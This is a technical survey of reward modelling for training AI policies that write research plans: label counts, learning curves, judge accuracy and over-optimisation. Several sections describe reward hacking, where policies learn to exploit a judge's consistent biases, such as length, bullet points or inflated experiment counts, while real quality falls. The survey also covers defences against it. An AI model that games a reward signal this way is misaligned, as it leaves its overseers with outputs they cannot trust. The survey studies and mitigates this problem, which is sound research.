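$$\text{accuracy} \approx 0.72 + 0.015 \ln\frac{D}{80{,}000} + 0.007 \ln\frac{P}{100}$$

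D is the number of comparisons and P is the number of parameters in billions. Bai and colleagues don't state the base of "log", but elsewhere they put log(64) at about 4.2, which is the natural logarithm. Doubling the data therefore adds 0.015 × 0.693 ≈ 0.0104, or 1.04 percentage points, very close to the figure for summaries. Doubling the model's size adds only about half a point, so doubling the data helped more here, the opposite of what Stiennon and colleagues found.

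For the 52-billion-parameter model, the formula gives:

| Comparisons | Implied accuracy |
|---|---|
| 500 | 63.9% |
| 5,000 | 67.4% |
| 50,000 | 70.8% |

The predicted gain of only seven points from a hundred times as many labels depends on the figure for 500, which is an extrapolation. Bai and colleagues drew their curves by measuring accuracy during single passes through the data. The helpfulness data had roughly 90,000 training comparisons, so 500 is about half a percent of the way through a run. Accuracy that early may depend as much on the training settings as on the labels. The formula also has no floor at 50%, and it predicts 55% after a single comparison.

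More importantly, Bai and colleagues had already trained the models on comparisons built from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia before using any of the crowdworkers' choices. The curve therefore shows what human labels add to a model that can already roughly predict which answers people like. A research project could similarly first train its reward model on pairs from reviews or citations, but a project that skips this step should expect much less from its first 500 labels.

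Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, measured the low end directly, again on summaries of Reddit posts. They trained a 13-billion-parameter model on 100, 1,000 and 5,000 comparisons without that kind of head start:

| Comparisons | Measured accuracy | Bai and colleagues' formula for a model of this size |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 53.4% | 60.5% |
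| 1,000 | 67.2% | 64.0% |
| 5,000 | 73.4% | 66.4% |

With 100 labels, the reward model's accuracy was indistinguishable from guessing, given a standard error of about two points on each measurement. Accuracy rose by about four points per doubling between 100 and 1,000 labels, and by almost three between 1,000 and 5,000. The second gain is doubtful because accuracy on a smaller test set of 200 pairs rose only from 68.5% to 69.5%, and because the team had used the larger set to decide when to stop training, which inflates accuracy on that set.

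The annotators took about a minute per comparison, so 5,000 comparisons took around 85 hours. TASTE's researchers spent about as many hours producing 92 pairs.

These curves come from models far weaker than today's, so a newer model may need fewer labels to reach the same accuracy on summaries. There is less reason to expect that for research plans, because newer models still do little better than chance on TASTE.

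### Why the gain per label varies so much

It would be convenient to have one number for how many labels a reward model needs. The same experiments with Reddit summaries show why there isn't one. Scheurer and colleagues also trained their model on 90,000 comparisons from Stiennon and colleagues' dataset, and tested both versions on both datasets:

| Training data | Accuracy on Scheurer's pairs | Accuracy on Stiennon's pairs |
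|---|---|---|
| 5,000 of Scheurer's pairs | 73.4% | 61.9% |
| 90,000 of Stiennon's pairs | 68.6% | 69.3% |

Each version did better on its own kind of data. The version trained on 5,000 matched pairs beat the one trained on 18 times as many pairs from elsewhere. The lead could be luck, since the two were practically equal on the smaller test set, but even a tie would be striking because the datasets are so similar. Both consist of short summaries of Reddit posts, and they differ mainly in which models wrote the summaries and which people judged them. Published papers differ from a policy's plans in far more ways.

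Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, compared four public datasets, using base models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. Accuracy rose most on SafeRLHF, a dataset about safe and harmful answers, by an average of 2.4 to 4.7 points per doubling of the data, depending on the model. Larger models gained less from each doubling than smaller ones.

Those gains were measured on test pairs from the same dataset as the training pairs. On RewardBench, an outside test with questions on chat, reasoning and safety, more data often made no difference and sometimes lowered accuracy. The choice of dataset mattered more than its size. UltraFeedback was best for chat at every size, Anthropic's data for reasoning and SafeRLHF for safety, and in one comparison 10,000 pairs from SafeRLHF beat 140,000 from Anthropic's data. A reward model can evidently get better at predicting one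 group's choices while getting worse at other tasks, and testing only on pairs from the training source will not reveal the decline.

The team also reversed 30% of the labels at random to test the effect of wrong labels, and the reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their accuracy. A reward model that started at 70% accuracy would therefore fall to between 55%, which is barely better than guessing, and 66.5%, which is a small loss. Given this range, Shen, Sharma and Qin are too generous in calling the datasets extremely robust to noise.

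The smaller losses are about what we would expect from the learning curves. When 30% of the labels are reversed, each label has (1 − 0.6)², or 0.16, of the value of a correct one, so the dataset is equivalent to a clean one about a sixth of its size. That undoes about 2.6 doublings and, at 1.1 points per doubling, lowers accuracy by roughly 3 points. Noise looks harmless in a dataset of 100,000 pairs because the curve is flat there, but it does much more damage at the start, where the curve is steep. In Scheurer and colleagues' experiment, cutting 1,000 labels to the equivalent of 160 would have removed most of what the reward model had learned.

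There is also no agreed point at which more data stops helping. Shen, Sharma and Qin note that the developers of Meta's language model Llama 2 saw accuracy still rising at 2.9 million comparisons. Tong and colleagues' judges also improved steadily up to 720,341 citation pairs.

### Judges that level off after a few thousand examples

Since 2025, several groups have reported good results from far fewer labels. Most of them use a *generative* reward model, a language model that writes out its judgement instead of producing only a number. Such a model can judge before it has seen any labels, so the labels only have to correct its judgement.

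*GFRIEND* (2025) describes a generative reward model trained on about 3,000 samples from a public set of 80,000. It beat other methods trained on the same amount of data, and on some tests it matched or beat models trained on full datasets. *CDRRM* (2026) uses one model to write a rubric for each question and another to judge with that rubric. The rubric writer reached an average score of 85.6 with 1,000 training examples and 86.0 with 12,000. The judge improved markedly between 1,000 and 3,000 examples, then stayed roughly level up to 20,000.

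The smallest number comes from Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, who used 70 preference pairs and did no training at all. Their method has three steps:

1. For each pair, a language model writes criteria that would explain why the winner is better. It then judges the pair by those criteria, and if it picks the wrong answer, it revises them, up to ten times.
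2. After every ten pairs, the system compares the meanings of all the criteria so far and keeps a varied set with little repetition. It stops when new pairs add nothing new, which happened after 70 pairs, with about 60 criteria left.
3. The model groups the criteria under five headings, and the result goes into the judge's prompt.

With this rubric, Qwen3-8B scored 80.9% on RewardBench2, a harder successor to RewardBench. Skywork-Reward-V2, built on the same model and trained on 26 million pairs, scored 78.2%. Xie and colleagues describe this as a 370,000-fold reduction in data.

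That ratio is misleading because Qwen3-8B already scored 74.4% with no rubric and 78.9% with a general judging prompt that people had written for another benchmark. The 70 pairs raised accuracy to 80.9%, a gain of 6.5 points over no rubric and 2 points over the existing prompt. The best version of Skywork-Reward-V2, built on a different 8-billion-parameter model, scored 86.5%. The rubric-based judge also takes more compute to run because it votes over five samples.

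The judge's performance depends on how it receives the labels. When Xie and colleagues put five labelled examples directly into Qwen3-8B's prompt, its score fell from 74.4% to 72.6%. Turning the examples into criteria and checking each criterion against its label worked better. This fits the mixed results on TASTE, where models drew crude rules from researchers' scores. A project's experts could also read the criteria, which takes minutes and would catch the crudest ones.

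Xie and colleagues suggest that so few pairs are enough because people judge chat answers by a small number of common principles. Research may also have such principles, and Goel and colleagues' general guidelines alone produced about half of their method's gain. But the disagreements on TASTE were often about whether an experiment would work, and no list of criteria contains that information. Xie and colleagues' method can stop at 70 pairs only because it searches for new criteria rather than better predictions.

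### How much better the chosen outputs get

Accuracy is only a means to an end. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, measured how good the outputs are that a reward model selects. They found that the largest achievable gain in quality grows roughly with

$$\sqrt{\log M}$$

where M is the number of comparisons. This is even slower growth than a fixed gain per doubling.

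Their theoretical argument is short. Suppose the quality of possible answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The best of m random answers is then about σ√(2 ln m) above average. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and in this model the labels carry no information about any others. Even a perfect use of the labels therefore cannot gain more than

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(1 + 2pM)}$$

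where p is the probability that a given answer is relevant to the prompt. If every answer were relevant, the limit would be 3.3 standard deviations for 100 comparisons and 4.5 for 10,000. The first hundred labels could in principle buy most of the improvement, although that would require using them perfectly.

To test the rule, the team trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. A 70-billion-parameter reward model replaced the human judges. For each of 128 new prompts, each small reward model picked the best of up to 8,192 answers, and the large one scored the picks. For the smallest model, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain, log M explained 99.0%, and a straight line in M explained only 57.1%. The data hardly distinguish √log M from log M for that model, but √log M fitted the two larger models significantly better. When simulated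 noise reversed about a third of the labels, the fit was slightly worse but the trend was the same.

A large reward model supplied all the labels in this experiment, and its choices are probably easier to predict than an expert's. The team increased the amount of data by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest dataset covered only two prompts. Part of the gain in accuracy may come from the variety of prompts instead of the number of labels. This is a reason for a project with few experts to spread its labels over many research goals.

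The theory also assumes that a label on one answer gives no information about other answers, but reward models are meant to learn features that good answers share. Estimating how many labels they need to do this requires a different kind of theory.

### Labels per feature

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analysed a simple reward model that describes each output with d numbers, called features, and computes the reward as a weighted sum of them. In a language model, the features can be the values in its last layer before the output, and a layer called a *head* holds the weights. If people choose according to the Bradley-Terry model, then after n comparisons the error in the learned weights is at most about

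$$C\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

for some constant C, leaving out a small term for the desired level of confidence. Halving the error takes four times as many labels, and a model with ten times as many features needs ten times as many labels for the same error.

This bound weights the error in each direction by how much the training pairs differ in that direction. If both plans in every pair have a control condition, the bound holds no matter what weight the model gives to controls.

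Such gaps in the data do little harm when a reward model only scores more pairs of the same kind, but they matter once a policy is trained to maximize the reward. Suppose that only two training pairs differ in whether a plan includes a mathematical proof, and the plan with the proof happened to win both. The best-fitting weight for proofs is then as large as the training procedure allows, and the policy will put a proof into every plan. Zhu and colleagues show that there are cases in which choosing the highest-scoring output fails at every n, even though the bound on the weights still holds. They propose a pessimistic reward, which lowers the scores of outputs unlike those in the training pairs. The loss in quality with this reward also shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), provided the data cover the good outputs.

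For example, two projects might each have a small seed set of expert labels. In the first, a language model scores each plan on a 10-item rubric, so the labels only have to determine 10 weights. The second trains a new head on the 4,096 features of a typical 8-billion-parameter model, with no prior information about which ones matter. Both use the simplest possible method, setting each weight to the average difference between winners and losers on that feature.

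Assume that the features vary independently and by equal amounts, and that the true score gaps between plans have a standard deviation of 1. An expert then picks the truly better plan 68% of the time, somewhere between the raw and the filtered labels on TASTE. The learned scores have a correlation r with the true ones of about

$$r = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + 5.9\,d/n}}$$

and they put a random pair in the right order with probability 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, the same formula that converted review scores into agreement rates. This gives:

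| Expert labels | 10 rubric items | 4,096 features |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 79% | 52% |
| 1,000 | 92% | 56% |
| 5,000 | 97% | 64% |
| 41,000 | 99% | 79% |

Accuracy here depends only on the ratio of labels to features, so 100 labels fit 10 weights as well as 41,000 labels fit 4,096. Tens or hundreds of expert labels can therefore calibrate a rubric but cannot train a reward model from scratch.

The right-hand column underestimates how well real reward models do. Scheurer and colleagues' model had about as many features, and it reached 67% with 1,000 labels, even though some of the test labels were probably wrong. Pretraining had presumably captured much of what people value in a summary in a few prominent features, so training didn't have to search all of them. Research quality may be less prominent. Xin and colleagues found that reward models trained for chat did no better than chance at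 picking the better idea in review-based pairs.

The accuracies in the left-hand column are too high, because they were calculated as if the ten items captured everything that makes a plan good. If the items capture only half of the variation in quality, accuracy is 66% with 100 labels and never rises above 75%. In that case, the 4,096-feature model would become more accurate than the rubric at about 24,000 labels, provided its features do capture everything. Errors by the model that scores the items would lower the rubric's maximum accuracy further.

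Even fitting only ten rubric weights requires a seed set in which plans differ on each item. If half of all plans satisfy an item, about 50 of 100 random pairs will differ on it. Those 50 pairs are enough to detect the item's value if the plan that satisfies it wins at least 64% of them, other things being equal. If 95% of plans satisfy the item, only nine or ten pairs will differ, and the win rate would have to be about 82%. A project can get more informative pairs without extra expert time by first having a model score many plans on the rubric, then sending experts pairs that differ on the items that rarely vary.

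The ten features can include measures other than rubric items, such as the prompted judge's overall score and the length of the plan. If feasibility affects the experts' ratings more than the judge's, the weight on length may be negative, which would correct for the judge's bias toward elaborate plans.

Asking experts to rank several plans at once does not remove the need for labels, because the pairs within a ranking are not independent. A ranking of four plans contains six pairs but adds only one to n in Zhu and colleagues' analysis of rankings. They also show that fitting the whole ranking at once is more efficient than splitting it into pairs, so a project that collects rankings should fit them whole.

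### Reported results by number of labels

Accuracy figures from different studies are hard to compare, partly because the test labels are noisy too. In the worked example, a reward model that gets the true order right 79% of the time would match a single expert's labels only 64% of the time, and a perfect model would match them only 68% of the time. A score of 68% on peer reviews can therefore come from a better reward model than a score of 80% on pairs with a wide gap in citations. The results for research are also single points from different tasks, so the column does not show a learning curve.

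| Study | Labels used | Source of the labels | Task | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Chat and summaries** | | | | |
| Xie and colleagues | 70 pairs | People | RewardBench2 | 80.9% (74.4% with none) |
| Scheurer and colleagues | 100 pairs | Hired annotators | Reddit summaries | 53.4% |
| Scheurer and colleagues | 5,000 pairs | Hired annotators | Reddit summaries | 73.4% |
| Bai and colleagues | 50,000 pairs | Crowdworkers | Helpful chat answers | 70.8% (from the formula) |
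| **Research** | | | | |
| Baig and colleagues | None | Prompted model | Pairs of AI safety proposals | 60% |
| Ho and colleagues | None | Prompted model | Sound against unsound proposals | 70% (implied) |
| Gu and colleagues | 2,000 ratings | One researcher | That researcher's pairs of model-written ideas | 77% or 80% |
| Gong and colleagues | 4,479 articles | Journal tiers | Pairs of management pitches | 84.3% |
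| Xin and colleagues | 19,670 pairs | Reviews, citations and synthetic pairs | Accepted against rejected ideas | 67.8% |
| Yu and colleagues | 24,445 submissions | ICLR ratings | Abstracts rated above or below 5.5 | 72% |
| Kale and colleagues | About 35,000 papers | Citations per year | Choosing one of five citation classes | 48.0% |
| Tong and colleagues | 720,341 pairs | Citations | Pairs with a wide citation gap | 82.7% |

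## What happens when a policy is trained against a weak reward

In tests so far, the stronger reward models and judges for research pick the better of two plans or ideas perhaps 60% to 80% of the time. Training against even a judge that barely beats chance can improve a policy's output if the judge's mistakes are random, but it fails when the policy finds mistakes that the judge makes every time.

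### What a 60% judge can do

Suppose that the quality of a policy's plans and the judge's scores for them are jointly normal, with correlation ρ. Inverting the formula that converted review scores into agreement rates gives the correlation for a judge with pairwise accuracy A:

$$\rho = \sin\left(\pi\left(A - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\right)$$

Now let the policy write seven plans for one goal, as in Xin and colleagues' trial, and let the judge pick one. The highest of seven random draws from a bell curve is on average 1.35 standard deviations above the mean. A fraction ρ of that advantage carries over to quality:

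| Judge's pairwise accuracy | ρ | Gain in quality from picking the best of seven | Chance that the pick is better than another random plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (best model on TASTE) | 0.31 | 0.42 standard deviations | 62% |
| 68% (IdeaReward on peer reviews) | 0.54 | 0.72 | 70% |
| 77% (human researchers on TASTE) | 0.75 | 1.01 | 78% |

More samples can make up for a weaker judge. The 60% judge would also gain 0.72 if it chose from 64 plans. This fits the experiment with citation judges, where an untrained judge produced most of the policy's improvement.

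The judge's scores exaggerate the progress. If each score is the plan's quality plus independent noise, a one-point rise in the score brings only ρ² points of quality on average. That is 0.56 for the 77% judge but only 0.10 for the 60% judge, so about nine tenths of the rise in the weaker judge's reward would be noise.

These gains depend on how accurately the judge compares plans for the same goal. On TASTE's 18 same-question pairs, Claude Fable 5 scored at best 47%. If that were its true accuracy, picking the plan it rated highest out of seven would lower quality by 0.13 standard deviations.

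### Where the errors stop being random

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes reward hacking as training that raises the average bias in a judge's scores instead of the quality of the outputs. A policy can learn to produce features that the judge consistently overrates, such as length, but it cannot learn to exploit random scoring errors.

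The feature that the reward model overrates may track quality at first. Suppose that a plan with n experiments has quality 12n − n², which rises up to six experiments and then falls because there are too many to finish. An untrained policy proposes between two and five experiments, so a reward model that learns "more experiments are better" ranks all of its plans correctly. Training then pushes the policy to twelve experiments, where quality is 0, compared with 20 for its worst early plans. Measuring the reward model's accuracy on the early plans would not have revealed this problem.

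### The curves from 2022

Researchers had often seen *over-optimisation*, in which the reward keeps rising while real quality stalls or falls, but the human labels needed to measure it were too expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human labellers with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, which labelled 100,000 pairs of answers to everyday instructions. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of those pairs. They then optimised a policy's answers against each small model and tracked how the gold model scored them.

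They optimised in two ways: by reinforcement learning, and by best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers and the reward model picks one. To measure how far each method had moved from the starting policy, they used the KL divergence, which is 0 when two policies give every answer the same probability. For best-of-n it is

$$KL = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

This comes to 1.1 for the best of seven and 5.9 for the best of a thousand. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the gold scores:

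$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

Here α measures how fast quality rises at first, and β how fast the reward model's errors reduce the gain. In best-of-n, the gain peaks at a distance of α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance. Halving β doubles both the highest gain and the distance at which it occurs. The team chose the best-of-n formula from runs with n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

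Larger reward models had a smaller β, and more training data gave higher gold scores and less over-optimisation. A policy five times as large gained less from training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance from the starting policy. Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further than best-of-n did for the same gain, though its gold score peaked higher.

Gao and colleagues point out that under simple assumptions, random noise alone could never make the gold score fall. They attribute most of the fall to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data, as with the twelve experiments.

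The gold model both supplied the labels and measured success, so the curves leave out any difference between what labellers choose and what is good. For research, this includes the difference between how good a plan seems when read and how well the experiment turns out.

### Why 2,000 comparisons is not a minimum

In the same experiments, reward models of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, and optimising against them barely raised the gold score. That figure is not a general minimum for other projects. Going over the same pairs four times did not help, but using four times as many pairs did, so the models lacked data rather than training steps.

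Gao and colleagues warned that this threshold of 2,000 comparisons might be an artefact of their setup. It was no lower for larger reward models, which contradicted other results inside OpenAI. Scheurer and colleagues' model reached 67% accuracy on summaries with only 1,000 comparisons. The gains that Aouad and colleagues measured with newer models followed one smooth curve from 600 comparisons upwards, which would be surprising if the models had learned almost nothing from the first 2,000.

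The threshold also depends on the reward model starting out unable to judge. Gao and colleagues added a new output layer to language models from the GPT-3 generation, and its scores were meaningless until it was trained. A prompted judge has some ability to judge before any reward-model training.

A project that trains a reward model from scratch may need more than 2,000 labels. The gold model's labels were always consistent, whereas an expert label at 68% agreement is worth 0.36 of a perfect one. Matching 2,000 perfect labels would therefore take about 5,600 expert labels.

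### A grader that was right four times in five

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* describes experiments closer to research, with rubrics for medical and scientific questions. The experiments trained a 7-billion-parameter policy against one of two graders and used a panel of three frontier models as an outside check. The weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, matched the panel's majority on 83% of medical items and 76% of science items. The strong grader, GPT-OSS-120B, matched it on 92% of items in each domain.

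With the weak grader, the reward rose sharply while the panel's scores soon levelled off. Every 25 steps, the team looked at the items the grader had newly started to accept. With the weak grader, the share of these items that all three panel models rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 28%. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the policy trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with the strong grader was still improving at the end.

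Both graders made the same kinds of mistake, but the weak one made about seven times as many. They accepted answers that met only part of a requirement, treated something implied as stated, or matched the topic without checking the claim. All three mistakes are easy to make with research plans. For example, a plan that mentions baselines can pass an item that asks for a particular baseline.

These figures make self-grading of research plans look riskier. In this comparison, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the same family and size as Goel and colleagues' grader, wrongly accepted 37% of all medical items. Goel and colleagues gave their grader stricter instructions, but their policy still diverged from the outside judge after about step 120.

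Using a stronger grader did not fix the flaws in the rubrics. Judges who used the rubric preferred the policy trained with the strong grader, but judges without a rubric preferred the untrained model. The trained policy's answers had become more complete but less accurate and less concise. Only a comparison made without the rubric, like the one by Goel and colleagues' experts, would reveal this problem.

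### Equal accuracy, different policies

Two reward models with nearly equal accuracy can train policies of very different quality. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two judges that scored 74.1% and 74.7% on a benchmark of human preferences and were also nearly tied on two others. Each was used to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but one policy improved and the other collapsed.

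Lai and colleagues attribute the difference to the judges' reasons for their choices. In their example, a judge correctly chooses a kind reply for someone whose presentation went badly, but chooses it because it has bullet points. Training on that judge's scores teaches the policy to write bullet points. Another model compared the judges' explanations with reference explanations. The judge behind the collapse gave the wrong reason for 59% of its correct choices, compared with 40% for the other judge.

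Across all seven trained policies, a judge's accuracy correlated with the policy's final performance at only 0.22 to 0.38, while the share of its choices that were right for the right reason correlated at 0.92 to 0.96. Much of this gap comes from the one policy that collapsed. Without it, the published scores give correlations of 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy and 0.81 to 0.92 for the stricter measure. Accuracy therefore predicts performance fairly well unless the judge has a flaw that training can exploit. The judge's explanations may reveal such a flaw early, and an expert can read them for twenty pairs in an afternoon.

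Other comparisons also found that a more accurate reward model does not reliably produce a better policy. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) reports a weak positive link between accuracy and the trained policy's performance. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found a negative link among the top models on RewardBench. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests predictions of individual users' preferences, found rank correlations of 0.03 to 0.37 between scores on three benchmarks and the results of reinforcement learning.

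A reward model's benchmark score predicts results much better when the model only selects among answers than when it trains a policy. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 answers. The models' benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of their picks. When the team used 17 of the models for reinforcement learning, those scoring anywhere from about 50 to 68 produced equally good policies. This held only if the reward model and the policy came from the same base model and used similar prompts. Otherwise, even some of the top-scoring reward models improved the policy little. Best-of-n only chooses among answers that the starting policy writes, so a fixed benchmark predicts its results better.

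That result complicates the practice of choosing a judge from another model family to avoid self-preference. It comes from trained reward models and may not apply to prompted judges. A short trial run with each candidate judge would be safer than relying on either argument.

### Scores that are too close together

A reward model can also rank every pair of outputs correctly and still train a policy slowly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang et al., 2025) studies *reward variance*, which is how widely the scores for one prompt spread over the outputs the policy is likely to write. Pairwise accuracy doesn't measure this spread, but in ordinary policy-gradient training, an output with a reward of 0.51 is reinforced hardly more than one with 0.50.

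They proved that the time needed to raise quality by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

$$V^{-1/3}$$

where V is the average reward variance at the start. If the variance is eight times smaller, this minimum time doubles. They also constructed a case in which a reward model that ranks almost every pair wrongly trains faster than a perfect one. The bad model gives a very high score to one good output, and the policy quickly learns to produce it.

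In the main experiment, a large reward model again supplied the true scores. The team trained five reward models, varying how many of the training pairs came from the policy's own outputs. They also took the true scores and squeezed them together without changing their order. Results for some of these rewards were:

| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's outputs | Accuracy on other models' outputs |
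|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs from the policy | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
| Half from the policy | 0.56 | 64% | 76% |
| None from the policy | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
| True scores | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |
| True scores, squeezed | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |

A perfectly accurate reward with squeezed scores raised true quality significantly more slowly than less accurate reward models. For the first couple of epochs, training on a learned reward model worked better than training on the true scores, but with longer training its gains levelled off sooner and could reverse. After one epoch, the gain in true quality correlated with reward variance at 0.83 and with an average of variance and accuracy at 0.94. Its correlation with accuracy alone was negative, mostly because the team had deliberately included the squeezed reward.

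GRPO should be less prone to slow training because it rescales each group's scores, though this also amplifies the judge's noise. Scoring a group of plans twice shows how much of the spread in scores is noise. If the two scores for the same plan differ as much as the scores of different plans do, most of the training signal is noise.

### Stopping early and staying close

The simplest remedy for over-optimisation is to stop training before the policy gets worse. The reward will not show when to stop, so the project needs a second measurement. *Rubric Dropout* gives a reason to trust an imperfect outside judge for this purpose. A fixed bias shifts all of the judge's scores by the same amount, so it cannot make them fall while the reward rises. However, biases are not always fixed. If the outside judge and the training judge both give higher scores for detail, both sets of scores will rise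 as the plans become more detailed.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* describes a check that requires only computing time and no outside judge. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the check compares how probable those answers are under the policy with and without the rubric. As the policy learns the rubric, the two probabilities move closer. In all four main runs, their closeness correlated with the panel's scores at 0.91 to 0.97 and peaked within 100 steps of them. The check can't detect a bad rubric.

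Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty, which holds the policy near its starting point, worked like early stopping. At a given distance from that point, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty. They cautioned that the result might depend on their training settings. A penalty can also slow real improvement, as it seems to have done for Goel and colleagues.

How far a policy can safely move depends on the number of labels behind the reward. In Aouad and colleagues' theory, the limit on the KL divergence should grow like

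$$K \approx \ln(pM)$$

where M is the number of comparisons and p is the chance that a labelled answer is relevant to a new prompt. Even with p = 1, this gives 4.6 for 100 comparisons and 9.2 for 10,000, so a hundred times the labels only doubles the limit. These numbers are too rough to use as settings. The team tested the theory by selecting and reweighting finished answers, and actual reinforcement learning uses up more divergence for the same gain.

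### Combining several judges

Averaging different reward models, or taking the lowest of their scores, reduces errors that they do not share. If four models each have 60% accuracy and their errors are independent, their average score has 68% accuracy. If half of the error variance is common to all four, the average reaches only 62%, and averaging even an unlimited number of such models would reach only 64%. Running four models takes four times the compute, so it makes sense to check first how often they make the same mistakes on the seed set.

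Razin and colleagues note another advantage of ensembles. A single reward model may give a policy's outputs nearly equal scores, but it is less likely that every member of an ensemble will. Still, according to the title of an earlier paper that Aouad and colleagues cite, ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

A project can get a similar effect with rubrics by randomly omitting some items at each step, so that the rubric varies during training. *RubricArmor* (2026) argues that such methods leave the rubric's defects in place, and proposes repairing them before training.

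### Fresh labels on what the policy writes now

The remedy that deals most directly with drift is to pause, label some of the policy's latest outputs and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their formula for reinforcement learning. If a run covers a total distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, the gain is

$$R = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d + \beta \ln k)$$

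The added term grows with the logarithm of k, so two stages bring 43% of the extra gain that five would. This estimate, which Gao and colleagues did not test, assumes that α and β stay the same in every stage. New labels also don't reduce the part of the shortfall that comes from random noise.

At TASTE's rate, 100 fresh pairs take nearly 100 hours. A project with few experts can probably manage the first one or two rounds, which are the most valuable. It should also keep its older pairs. In Razin and colleagues' experiment, a reward model trained with half of its pairs from the policy was almost as accurate on the policy's outputs as one trained only on pairs from the policy, and it was far more accurate on other outputs.

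### Searching for plans that the reward gets wrong

A project can also look for a reward model's mistakes before the policy finds them. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, do this with a method called REFORM:

1. They train one model to write good answers and another, on reversed preferences, to write bad ones.
2. The good model writes an answer word by word. At each step, the method chooses among the likeliest next words, favouring those that lower the reward. The result should be a good answer with a low score.
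3. The bad model does the reverse, producing a bad answer with a high score.
4. If a new answer's score puts it on the wrong side of the original pair, the method adds it to the training data with the correct label.

They did this for the 5% of training pairs that the reward model found easiest, which added about 10% to the data. Accuracy fell slightly on two sets of chat data about helpfulness and safety, from 63.3% to 62.7% and from 68.8% to 67.0%, but with 512 test pairs in each set, those drops could be due to chance. The reward models were generally more robust to padded answers, repeated harmful phrases and misspelled harmful words, though they did slightly worse with capital letters.

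The method depends on knowing which answers are good. This is fairly easy to judge for harmfulness, but at the cold start of a research project no model reliably writes good plans. Bad plans are easier to obtain because flaws that experts have described can be inserted into a plan. A model could then reword each flawed plan until the reward model scores it above the unflawed original. Each success is a labelled pair that shows how the policy could earn reward with a worse plan. Pathmanathan and Huang warn that no such search will find every failure.

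## How many expert comparisons show that training worked

Even after researchers have searched for a reward model's mistakes, they need evidence from outside the training loop that the policy has improved. Experts usually compare plans the policy wrote before and after training, without knowing which is which. If they pick the trained policy's plan more than half the time, training may have worked, but with few comparisons the result could also be luck.

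### From a win rate to a sample size

Suppose training changed nothing, so the true win rate is 50%. Over n comparisons, the observed rate will still vary around 50%, with a standard error of 0.5/√n. By convention, a result is significant at the 5% level if it lies more than 1.96 standard errors from 50%. A project also wants a good chance of getting such a result when the improvement is real. For an 80% chance (80% power), the true win rate p has to lie about 0.84 standard errors beyond that threshold. Solving for n gives

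$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.5 + 0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p - 0.5}\right)^2$$

The hours below assume 45 minutes per comparison, as in Goel and colleagues' expert study:

| True win rate | Comparisons needed | Expert hours |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20 | 15 |
| 70% | 47 | 35 |
| 65% | 85 | 64 |
| 60% | 194 | 146 |
| 55% | about 780 | about 585 |

Expert errors pull the measured win rate towards 50%, so more comparisons are needed to show that training worked. Suppose the trained policy's plan is better for 80% of goals. Experts who always recognised the better plan would need 20 comparisons to show it. Experts who are right 80% of the time, as the strong-confidence labels on TASTE are, would report a win rate of 68% and need about 60. Experts who are right 62% of the time would report 57% and need about 380.

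Ties add almost nothing to this test. In Xin and colleagues' trial, IdeaReward's pick beat GPT-5.5's on 19 topics and lost on 11, with 30 ties. If 19 in 30 is the true win rate, it would take about 108 topics with a winner to show that IdeaReward wins more often than it loses. With half of all topics tied, that means about 216 topics in all.

The table's figures also hold only if the project runs the check once. If training had no effect on quality and the project tested ten checkpoints with 47 comparisons each, the best checkpoint would still win about 61% of its comparisons on average. A project that picks a checkpoint this way needs new comparisons to test that checkpoint.

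### Verdicts that share an expert or a goal

The formula counts independent comparisons. If groups of m verdicts share an expert or a research goal, and two verdicts in the same group have a correlation of c, then n verdicts are worth only

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)c}$$

Goel and colleagues' experts showed little agreement about which goals were exceptions, so c was close to zero for goals, and asking three experts about each goal lost little information. But only 25 experts gave the 300 verdicts, about 12 each. If some experts like detailed plans more than others do, and verdicts from the same expert therefore have a correlation of 0.05, the 300 verdicts are worth about 194 independent ones. That is still far more than the 47 needed if the true win rate is 70%.

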